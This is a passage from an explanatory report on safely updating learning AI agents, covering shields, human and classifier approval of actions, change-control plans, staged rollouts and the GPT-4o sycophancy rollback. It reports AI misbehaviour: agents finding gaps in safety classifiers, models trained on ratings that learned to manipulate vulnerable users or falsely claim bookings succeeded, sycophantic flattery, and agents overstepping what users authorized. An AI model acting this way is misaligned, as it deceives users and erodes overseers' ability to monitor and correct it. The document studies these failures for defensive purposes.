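The tank's designer can take the maximum inflow from the pump's specifications, but nobody can list everything a customer, a website or a bank might do in response to an agent. MENTOR's game covers only the tool results that its rules mention. Tether avoids prediction by first trying the command on a disposable copy, but the shop cannot copy the bank to test a transfer.

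The shop most wants to enforce the rule "never pay a false claim", but that rule depends on facts the shield doesn't have. A shield can require a photograph, but someone or something must judge whether the photograph is genuine. That judgement can be wrong, and its error rate can change as fraudsters adapt.

A sequence of individually permitted actions can also cause harm. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plans medical evacuations. The agent requests the protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line, adds ammunition to the cargo and sends the aircraft across. Each call is acceptable alone, but together they misuse the medical emblem. The researchers' shield combines separate checks on location, timing and text. In their simulation, it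 prevented every violation, and four in five blocked missions still reached a permitted outcome. However, the shield can detect this combination only because someone wrote a rule for it.

The shop's most likely loss involves no forbidden combination, so a shield that blocks only those combinations would not prevent it. After the bad update described earlier, the agent wrongly pays out an extra 4,000 dollars a day, but every payment is within the limit. A cap on total daily refunds would bound such losses whatever the policy learned. If the shop normally refunds 70,000 dollars a day, a cap of 75,000 allows at most 5,000 more. Refunds after the bad update would still fall under that cap, while legitimate refunds on a busy day after Christmas could exceed it and leave honest customers waiting.

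### When blocked actions enter the training data

Alshiekh and colleagues consider two ways to learn from an action that the shield replaces. Suppose the controller proposes opening the valve at 95 litres and the shield keeps it closed. The learner can penalize the proposal, which discourages it without flooding the tank. Or it can credit the proposal with the reward from keeping the valve closed. The controller then has no reason to stop proposing it, because opening the valve at 95 litres appears harmless in its training data. Neither method guarantees a policy that is safe without the shield, so the shield has to stay on after training.

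Crediting an outcome to the proposed action is risky if the shield's rules may change. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a 300-dollar refund without approval, and the shield replaces it with a request for a photograph. The customer sends one, gets the refund after an employee approves it and leaves a top rating. If training credits that rating to the proposal, the next update makes the agent more likely to propose unapproved refunds. The shield continues to block them, so nobody sees any harm. But if the shop raises the limit on unapproved refunds to 500 dollars, the agent immediately starts paying them.

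Penalizing blocked actions has a different drawback, because it can teach the agent to avoid harmless ones. In one of the grid worlds, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest route. If the shop in the earlier example penalized every blocked action, more than four in five penalties would fall on harmless actions, and the agent would learn to avoid legitimate refunds. An agent that writes its own lessons could make the same mistake if it noted that "refunds for electronics fail" and kept following that note after the shop corrected the shield.

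The shop could instead train only on the executed actions, meaning those the shield let through or substituted, but it must then calculate the importance ratios from the probabilities after shielding. Suppose the deployed policy proposes an immediate refund in 70% of cases and a request for a photograph in 20%, the candidate proposes them in 80% and 15%, and the shield replaces every immediate refund with a request for a photograph. Customers then receive that request in 90% of cases under the deployed policy and 95% under the candidate, a ratio of 1.06. If the shop used the policies' own probabilities, it would get 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and wrongly conclude that the candidate leads to fewer such requests. To avoid this error, the log must record both the proposed action and the executed one.

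Training also rewards any permitted action that scores well, including harmful ones that the rule's author overlooked. The agent may take those harmful actions more often with each update, without breaking the rule. The shield's guarantee still holds after those updates, but its measured error rates may no longer apply. Tether's 4.7%, for example, was measured with particular agents on recorded tasks, so a shop that updates its agent every day would have to keep measuring how often the shield blocks harmless actions and how much harm it lets through.

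## Human approval of single actions and of whole updates

A formal shield enforces only rules that somebody has written down. A person can also block an action that no rule covers, either by checking actions one at a time or by deciding whether an update goes live. Both take the person's time and depend on the person paying attention.

### From a person's blocks to a classifier

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person review each action a learning agent proposed in three Atari games. The person saw the screen and the proposed action. If the action would cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. Two of the researchers did this for the first four and a half hours of training, with the game slowed down.

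They then trained an image classifier to imitate the recorded decisions, and the classifier did the blocking for the remaining 12 to 24 hours. They set its threshold low so that it would miss as few catastrophes as possible, accepting some false alarms.

| Game | What the researchers defined as a catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle comes close to the bottom of the screen | None |
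| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, the agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a person can prevent at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not qualify, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Many false refund claims would not qualify either, because an employee who sees only the claim can't tell it from an honest one.

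The researchers also tried penalizing catastrophes without blocking them. The agents then caused far fewer, but the rate never fell to zero. In Pong, this was because the agent kept learning. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, it rarely encountered it, and further training overwrote what it had learned. An agent that kept training attempted 0.012 catastrophes per game, compared with 0.003 when its weights were frozen and none when its random choices were also turned off. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. A shop therefore shouldn't remove its checks after a few good months if the agent is still learning.

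### Why Road Runner went worse

In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment on Level 1, because it then repeats part of that level, where points are easier to get than on Level 2. Any death that the classifier missed therefore earned the agent extra points.

The first classifier worked well for about 16 million frames, but then the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The agent had learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, its pursuer. That position looked unlike the others on screen, which is presumably why the classifier failed there. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001.

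The Pong classifier, by contrast, stopped even an agent that had earlier been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Its task was much simpler, because every catastrophe in Pong looks alike. Wrongful refunds take many forms, like the deaths in Road Runner, and an agent that learns from customer ratings can get higher ratings by finding a form the classifier misses. Road Runner counted every death, so the researchers could see that the classifier had failed, but the shop would have to wait two weeks for the finance department's report.

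### Rarer catastrophes cost more to label

A classifier needs examples of catastrophes, and the person has to sit through all the harmless actions in between. Saunders and colleagues estimate the labour as

labelling time = time per action × actions per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, each human decision took 0.8 seconds, one action in 166 was catastrophic, and the classifier needed 120 examples of catastrophic actions. The labelling time was therefore 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the zone, only about one action in 100,000 was catastrophic. Starting with an agent that had this lower rate would have made labelling take about 600 times as long: 9.6 million seconds, or about 110 days without a break.

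The same formula applies to the refund shop. Suppose an employee needs 30 seconds per request and the classifier again needs 120 examples. If one request in 25 leads to an obviously wrong refund, the employee has to read 3,000 requests, which takes 25 hours. The shop would have far fewer examples of its most expensive mistake, a 5,000-dollar transfer that happens once every five days, or in one request in 10,000. Collecting 120 of those would take 10,000 hours of reading and 600 days of traffic.

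The estimate is higher for harder games. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from, and Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would have to watch for a year or more. They suggest training an agent in simulation to seek out catastrophes, which makes examples more frequent. Another suggestion is to call the person only when the agent nears danger or something unfamiliar. The program that decides when to call must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe, which is nearly as hard as the original problem. If the task can wait, as a refund can but a car about to hit something can't, the system can hold an unfamiliar action until a person has reviewed it.

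Recent work on robots automates more of the supervision. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes a second agent that trains alongside the robot's policy and learns when to take over, what to do instead and when to hand back control. A person still steps in if needed. This saves labour, but the supervising agent is also learning during operation, so it can get worse too.

### Permission prompts in coding agents

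The most common form of human approval today is the permission prompt. A coding agent proposes a command, such as one that deletes a folder, and waits for the user to allow it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts according to the company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

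According to the announcement, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Users' approval habits also change with experience. The Decoder, reporting on an Anthropic study from February 2026, says new users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. According to jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a summary of the same study, the share exceeds 40% among users with at least 750 sessions, while the rate at which users interrupt the agent rises from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users seem to watch the agent and step in when needed instead of checking every step. That works for mistakes a user can undo, but it is too late to interrupt an agent once it has deleted a database. Anthropic cautions in its own text, which The Greek Courier reposted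 as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users eventually changing that setting.

### Two explanations for a 97% approval rate

An approval rate depends on both how often the agent asks for something bad and how well the user checks. Suppose an employee at the shop approves 97 of 100 refunds. The review was perfect if the three rejected refunds were the only wrong ones, but almost worthless if ten were wrong and the employee rejected three at random.

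To tell them apart, the shop could plant known false claims among the real ones and count how many the employee rejects. It could also have a second person re-examine a sample of approved refunds, and check whether the employee rejects claims less often later in the shift. The shop could also measure the time per decision, since one second is too short to check an order history.

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is strong evidence that inattention explains part of the high approval rate, especially in long sessions.

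The exact figure may not apply to ordinary work. The testers used an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was about to make automatic approval the default. But real users would have to be several times more attentive than the testers for prompts to stop most dangerous commands.

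Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they are evidently reading them, though they may be objecting to the design more than to any danger. An employee who reviews one update a week may likewise pay more attention than one who approves 300 refunds a day.

### Classifiers that approve in the user's place

Claude Code's auto mode, the language-model reviewer from the comparison with Tether, lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without review. For every other action, a fast first stage either allows or blocks it, erring towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons about the case before deciding.

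Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees and misses on 52 real cases where the agent went beyond what the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Synthetic data theft missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all false alarms, but it also lets more harmful actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorize overwriting the shared version history. Likewise, "please sort out this complaint" wouldn't authorize a $300 payment at the shop.

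False alarms also add up over a task. At 0.4% per action, a run of 25 checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong block. The agent usually needs only one retry after a block, because it receives the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to decide.

Auto mode blocked 89.0% of the commands planted in the testers' sessions. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve would have raised the share blocked to only 89.6%. The classifier is clearly the better check for ordinary users who have stopped reading prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

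Other results depend heavily on how testers choose the cases. Apollo Research, a safety organization, inserted synthetic attacks into coding sessions, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81% in an outside test of 128 deliberately ambiguous situations. In another test, none of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through planted instructions succeeded in auto mode. But even with the checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the classifier to stop.

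Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so differences in their tasks may explain part of the gap.

None of these tests used an agent that was learning from its own results while the classifier checked it. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier, so the agent can't use them to get an action approved. This doesn't prevent an agent from finding a gap in the classifier by trial and error, as the Road Runner agent did. An agent that the shop rewards for completed tasks could do the same with the 17%.

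### Approving a plan for future updates

Medical device regulators deal with the approval of whole updates because manufacturers want to retrain their models after release. In the United States, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A 2022 law exempted changes that follow a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the device.

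The plan has three parts, which the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) sets out:

- A description of the planned changes, including how often they will happen and whether software will install them automatically.
- A protocol for making each change. It covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and the way updates reach users.
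- An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the tests control those risks.

One of the guidance's hypothetical examples is an intensive care alarm that detects when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain the model to give fewer false alarms. The plan sets in advance how much sensitivity the new model may lose relative to the original. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it without asking the FDA again. But if the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer needs a new review to advertise this improvement, because the plan didn't cover prediction.

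A planned change can also lose its exemption if the manufacturer departs from the protocol. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings but must apply again because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one in the plan. A manufacturer that releases a change that breaches its plan risks legal action, including seizure of the device.

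Comparing the alarm with the original model stops small losses from adding up over many updates, as a fixed reference policy does. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under such a plan to Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the original pass marks for overall accuracy on patients whose data was not used in training. For subgroups of patients, however, it was compared with the previous version, which leaves more room for gradual decline over repeated updates.

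The FDA is willing to consider automatic updates, but notes that they add complexity and suggests that manufacturers set firm boundaries for them. It also asks whether the manufacturer has criteria for returning to an earlier version. Change control plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found them in 28 of the 168 AI-enabled devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%).

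The FDA's current version of the guidance, from August 2025, recommends the same three parts. How the approach will apply to language models remains open. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI. Lenz (2026) explains in *Regulating a Moving Target* that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance. It contains 26 questions, some about agents. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, one risk the paper names is that manufacturers have limited insight into models they get from other companies. A manufacturer can hardly plan changes in advance if its supplier decides when the model changes. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper has drawn more than 500 comments with conflicting advice.

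### The European rule for systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, such as those that evaluate job candidates. These systems must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the act's requirements. Article 43(4), which myctrl.tools reproduces as *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn after release, a change doesn't count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

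The explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered these changes. It lists changes that can require a new assessment, such as a new operating system, software architecture or intended purpose. A recruitment system could therefore keep adjusting how it ranks applicants within documented limits, but would need a new assessment before it started deciding on dismissals.

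Article 43(4) doesn't specify how precisely the provider must describe future changes. A description such as "the agent adapts to user feedback" would cover almost any change, but nobody could meaningfully assess it in advance. The boundary is particularly unclear for agents. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, includes a case study on adding agentic capabilities to a general-purpose system. The act is also changing, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the amendments as of 30 July 2026.

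Neither regime is likely to cover a refund agent, but the shop could write its own plan. The plan might allow weekly retraining on claims that the finance department has checked. A candidate would pass if, on 2,000 new claims, its rates of false payments and wrongful refusals were each at most one percentage point above those of the policy the accountants approved in January. A person would have to approve any new tool, new type of product or higher payment limit. The managers would review the plan carefully once, instead of approving 52 updates a year with decreasing attention. The plan would still miss any harm that its tests don't measure.

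### Reading a text change and testing a weight change

A person can read a text update. If the agent adds the rule "refund at once when the customer mentions a lawyer", an employee can see immediately that fraudsters will exploit it. A test on past conversations might not reveal this. If only one customer in 100,000 currently mentions a lawyer, a sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including such a customer.

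Reading a rule reveals less about how the model will apply it. An employee can't tell from the harmless-sounding "Be generous to loyal customers" whether refunds will rise by 2% or by 50%. A new rule may also conflict with one written months ago. The shop therefore has to put text changes through the same statistical acceptance tests as new weights. And if the agent writes 50 rules a day, reading them becomes as routine as clicking through permission prompts.

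A weight update can change millions of numbers, and a reviewer would learn nothing from reading them. The reviewer has to rely on tests, which catch common faults much better than rare ones. If none of 1,000 test conversations is harmful, the shop can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful conversations is below 0.3%. With 2,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to six harmful conversations daily.

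The shop can check some of the effects of a weight change by running the same 10,000 past requests through the old and new versions. An employee then reads the 50 requests for which the probability of a payment rose most. If many of them contain the same unusual phrase, the new version has learned to make payments more often in response to it, which an average over all requests would not show. This test covers only phrases that customers have already used, so the employee should also write some requests that a fraudster might try next.

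## Staged rollout: Lyft's ride matching and the withdrawn GPT-4o update

A staged rollout exposes a new policy to live traffic in increasingly large steps, while keeping the old version ready in case something goes wrong. This shows how real customers react to the policy, which past or invented requests can't do.

### From shadow mode to an A/B test

In shadow mode, the candidate receives live requests but customers see only the deployed policy's answers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues describe an example at Airbnb in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026). Airbnb's old support assistant used one language model both to choose an action and to write the reply, and the new assistant splits these jobs between two models. When engineers ran the same requests through both assistants, the old one referred to made-up actions in 2.1% of turns and the new one in none.

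Airbnb also set fixed pass marks, such as at least 90% correct answers. The new system passed with 91.7%, although the old one scored 92.6%. On about 1,000 turns, that difference could be due to chance, but a fixed pass mark can let through a system slightly worse than the one it replaces.

Shadow mode doesn't expose customers to the candidate but, like a test on logged requests, it can't show how they would reply. The shop would also have to block the candidate's tool calls, or customers would get two refunds.

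A canary deployment sends a small share of real requests to the new version to find faults serious enough to stop the release. An A/B test randomly assigns users to the old or new version to estimate how much better or worse the new one is. In Airbnb's A/B test, the share of problems solved without staff rose by an estimated 5.1 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to +12. The test exposed too few customers for the company to be sure that the new version solved more problems.

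The shop should assign versions by customer, not by request. Otherwise a fraudster could resubmit a claim until the more generous version answered.

### How many sessions it takes to see a rare harm

Suppose an update causes a serious harm once in 100,000 sessions. The probability that a canary of 100,000 sessions contains at least one case is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 63%

More than a third of such canaries would therefore contain no case. A canary needs about 300,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of containing at least one. A service with 500 million weekly users would reach that number within half a day by sending 1% of its traffic to the candidate. The refund shop, with 20 canary requests a day, would take 41 years to reach it.

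Someone also has to notice the case. If reviewers recognize only half of such cases, the canary must be twice as large. And a single case doesn't show that the update caused it, because the old version may have the same fault. Suppose the old rate is one in 100,000 and the update doubles it. An A/B test then needs about 1.8 million sessions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

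Some harms also take longer to appear than the canary lasts. A two-day canary at the shop would end 12 days before the finance department reported the first false claims. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026), Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues account for this delay in an automatic system that puts every retrained model through a two-stage canary. The system checks for corrupted input data immediately, since this requires no outcomes, but makes comparisons that need the true outcome only on cases old enough for it to have arrived. Under that rule, the shop would have to wait until day 16 for the full result of a two-day canary. Such a wait is impractical for a product like Cursor's code completion, which Behdin and colleagues say has an update cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours.

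Caution can also reduce performance. Sadeghian and colleagues tested their system on 13 streams of data. Their score was the number of correct predictions minus penalties for retraining, alerts and rollbacks. When the penalty for retraining was no larger than that for one wrong prediction, removing the canary raised the score on 11 of the 13 streams, presumably because good updates no longer had to wait. At higher retraining penalties, the system beat three simpler policies on four streams. But the score counts every wrong prediction equally, so it gives no extra weight to preventing a rare disaster.

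### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback restores an earlier version, but it can't undo what the agent has already done, such as sending an email or paying a claim. If the shop sent 10% of its traffic to the update that wrongly pays an extra 5% of requests, it would lose $5,600 in the two weeks before the finance department noticed, a tenth of the loss from a full release.

The withdrawn version can also influence later ones, because its conversations and the ratings that successful fraudsters gave it remain in the log. The shop has to exclude them from the next round of training. If the agent writes its own memories or rules, the rollback must restore those as well as the weights.

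### How Lyft's matching learns

*A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally et al., 2023) describes how Lyft, a ride-hailing company, let an algorithm keep learning in the matching system at the centre of its business. Every few seconds, Lyft collects the waiting riders and available drivers and decides whom to match. Sending the nearest driver can worsen a shortage, because when drivers are scarce, the nearest one may be far away. Drivers then spend more time travelling to pickups, which leaves fewer of them available.

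The new algorithm estimates how much a driver at a given place and time will earn over the next few hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn 300 dollars and another earns 150, the estimate is 225. After each match, the algorithm corrects its estimate for the driver's starting point:

new value = old value + learning rate × (fare + value at destination − old value)

Suppose a trip from Oakland to San Francisco pays 45 dollars, and a driver who arrives there can expect to earn another 200, after discounting for the time the trip takes. The total of 245 dollars is 20 more than the old estimate of 225 for Oakland. With a learning rate of 0.01, the estimate rises to 225.20. A location's estimate gradually falls while a driver waits there without a match.

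The algorithm scores each possible match by the same difference, adjusted for the chance of a cancellation, and chooses the combination of matches with the highest total score. If another rider requests a 60-dollar trip to a suburb where the driver can expect to earn only 140 dollars afterwards, the difference is −25. The trip to San Francisco scores higher despite its lower fare.

These estimates change continuously, with no acceptance gate between updates. In Miami, they rose above the previous week's level on New Year's Eve, when demand was high and drivers were scarce, and returned to it a few days later. Earlier systems of this kind learned from historical data and then kept their estimates fixed for perhaps a week.

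Other features of the design limit the damage from a bad estimate. The algorithm can only match riders with drivers, so a mistake usually means a longer wait or a less profitable trip. Lyft also built each estimate as a weighted sum of simple factors, such as zone, time and vehicle type, rather than using a deep neural network, which Azagirre and colleagues considered too opaque for such a critical system. Even so, an early version did not account for some details of the market and recommended poor matches in a significant number of cases.

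### Why Lyft switched whole cities back and forth

Lyft couldn't evaluate the algorithm with an ordinary A/B test because both groups of riders would share the same drivers. Suppose 100 drivers are available and each version would normally serve 50 riders. If the new version gets five drivers who would have served the other group, it serves 55 riders and the old one serves 45. The test shows a 22% advantage, although the total number of riders served is still 100. The test can also understate the benefit, because if the new version moves drivers to places where both groups need them, the old version's results improve too.

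Lyft instead used a switchback experiment, in which a whole region alternates between the two versions. In a simplified example with one-hour periods, Azagirre and colleagues randomly choose which version runs in the first hour of each pair and use the other in the second. The following week, every hour gets the opposite version, so both versions run on Monday mornings and Saturday nights. Each region has its own random schedule. The researchers discard data from just before and after each switch, when the effects of the two versions mix.

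One-hour periods proved too short. After a switch to the learning algorithm, most measures took two or three hours to settle, because drivers move to better places only as passengers take them there. The periods therefore had to last more than four hours. Six-hour periods, for example, give only 28 observations per region per week instead of 168, so the experiment has to run longer. Real World Data Science's *Determining the best way to route drivers for ridesharing via reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a statistical method that accounts for these delayed effects and allows a test to end early if the new version is clearly better.

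Lyft ran the experiment for weeks in 2021, in all its cities. The results were:

| Measure | Change with the learning algorithm |
|---|---|
| Requests for which Lyft found no driver | −13% |
| Cancellations by riders | −3% |
| Rides rated five stars | +1% |
| Revenue | More than 30 million dollars a year extra |

The percentages are relative, so if 4% of requests had previously found no driver, the new figure would be about 3.5%. The revenue figure comes from Lyft's internal models, and most of the researchers worked for the company, but the experiment was large and well designed. Lyft introduced the algorithm everywhere later that year.

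The experiment tested an update rule rather than a fixed policy. Lyft approved the rule once, after seeing how it behaved over weeks of changing conditions, and then let the estimates change without further approval. The experiment alternated between periods with the algorithm on and off, so the company also got repeated practice in turning it off.

A switchback test can miss slow effects because the same drivers and riders experience both versions. If the new version gradually drove people away from Lyft, the numbers would fall in both sets of periods. Continuous learning also complicates other tests. Sébastien Martin, one of the researchers, points out in Kellogg Insight's *At Their Best, Self-Learning Algorithms Can Be a "Win-Win-Win"* (2023) that a team testing prices wants everything else to stay constant, but the matching algorithm keeps changing.

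### How the GPT-4o update passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users even when it shouldn't. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that score each answer for qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been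 limiting sycophancy.

As a made-up example, suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 0.5 lower than an honest one, while user ratings score it 0.8 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 90% and ratings 10%, the flattering answer scores 0.37 lower overall. At equal weights, it scores 0.15 higher, so changing only the weights makes training favour flattery over honesty.

The checks before release gave conflicting results:

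| Check | Result | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Generally good | No release test measured sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The measures said too little about sycophancy |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model "felt" slightly off | Sycophancy was not an explicit part of the testing |

OpenAI's safety tests focused on malicious users rather than on whether the model agreed too readily with ordinary ones. Testers were uneasy about the update, but its metrics were good, and OpenAI released it because users had responded well. The company later said this was the wrong decision.

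Press reports describe a more explicit warning. Hill and Valentino-DeVries investigated the episode for the New York Times in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. In the Khaleej Times copy of their article, four employees say that users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The Decoder's summary of the investigation says that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it anyway. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. If the press account is right, OpenAI's testers had identified the problem, but the release process gave more weight to a measure of popularity than to their warning.

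The update also violated OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave and discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted.

### Withdrawal and new release rules

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on a Friday and recognized the problem by Sunday. That night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Changing the prompt was faster, but removing what the model had learned required going back to the old weights.

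ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. An update that seriously harmed one in 100,000 of that many people would harm 5,000. The rollback could not undo what users had done on the model's advice, and The Decoder notes that the restored version was not free of sycophancy either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in March, before the update, OpenAI's leaders were receiving puzzling emails from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had.

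In its longer account, OpenAI promised several changes to its release process:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and improve its other evaluations and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a version before the general release.
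- It would announce even subtle updates and describe their known limitations.

In the shorter account, OpenAI also promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight in how it uses feedback. In its November 2025 investigation, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had made the chatbot safer and asked whether this would hurt its growth. A safer product doesn't show that the company follows the new rules. The real test would be an update that users love but expert testers distrust, and outsiders would learn about it only if OpenAI published the case or an employee talked.

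### How training on approval can harm a minority

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), published five months before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues showed how ratings can teach a model to treat some users badly. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They repeated the cycle of conversations, ratings and training several times, as a company might after release.

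In one setting, users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as drug use. Only 2% of the users gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognize these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

An average rating can hide this. Suppose 70% of ordinary users approve of the chatbot before and after training, while approval among the vulnerable 2% rises from 50% to 95% because the chatbot now tells them what they want to hear. Average approval rises from 69.6% to 70.5%. An A/B test would show an improvement, although no one is better off and one user in 50 gets dangerous advice.

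In another setting, an agent's travel-booking tool returned an error that users couldn't see. Users gave the agent bad ratings when it admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. The refund shop could face the same problem if customers rated its agent before checking their bank accounts.

Adding examples of safe behaviour, up to 75% of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, this filtering made the misbehaviour harder to detect, because the agent stopped lying and instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by questioning whether the weather was right for the trip.

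Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model scored the same as the original. A test set that doesn't include the vulnerable users' cues can't trigger the behaviour.

The users in this experiment were language models, and the researchers made the vulnerable ones easy to recognize by describing them as gullible or dependent. The model still learned to target them without these explicit descriptions, and larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour from such ratings. The experiment shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens with real users.

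### Evidence from real users

Han, Chen and colleagues trained Meta's chatbot on reactions from real users, as they describe in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users can mark an answer with a heart, which they do for about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a model to predict these hearts and used its predictions as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each:

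| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. In some cases, the version with the highest weight said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still talking. A KL penalty against the starting model didn't prevent this.

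The live test measured hearts, the same signal that training had maximized, so it could show that the model had become better at getting hearts but not that users were better off. The side effects showed up in the other measures and in the conversations themselves. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where some users may be especially vulnerable. The study doesn't show whether the model harmed any of them.

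In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for such harm in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used a language model to flag conversations in which Claude could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgements or make personal decisions for them. Fewer than one conversation in 1,000 fell into the most common severe category, in which Claude might distort a user's picture of reality, for example by confirming their belief that others were persecuting them.

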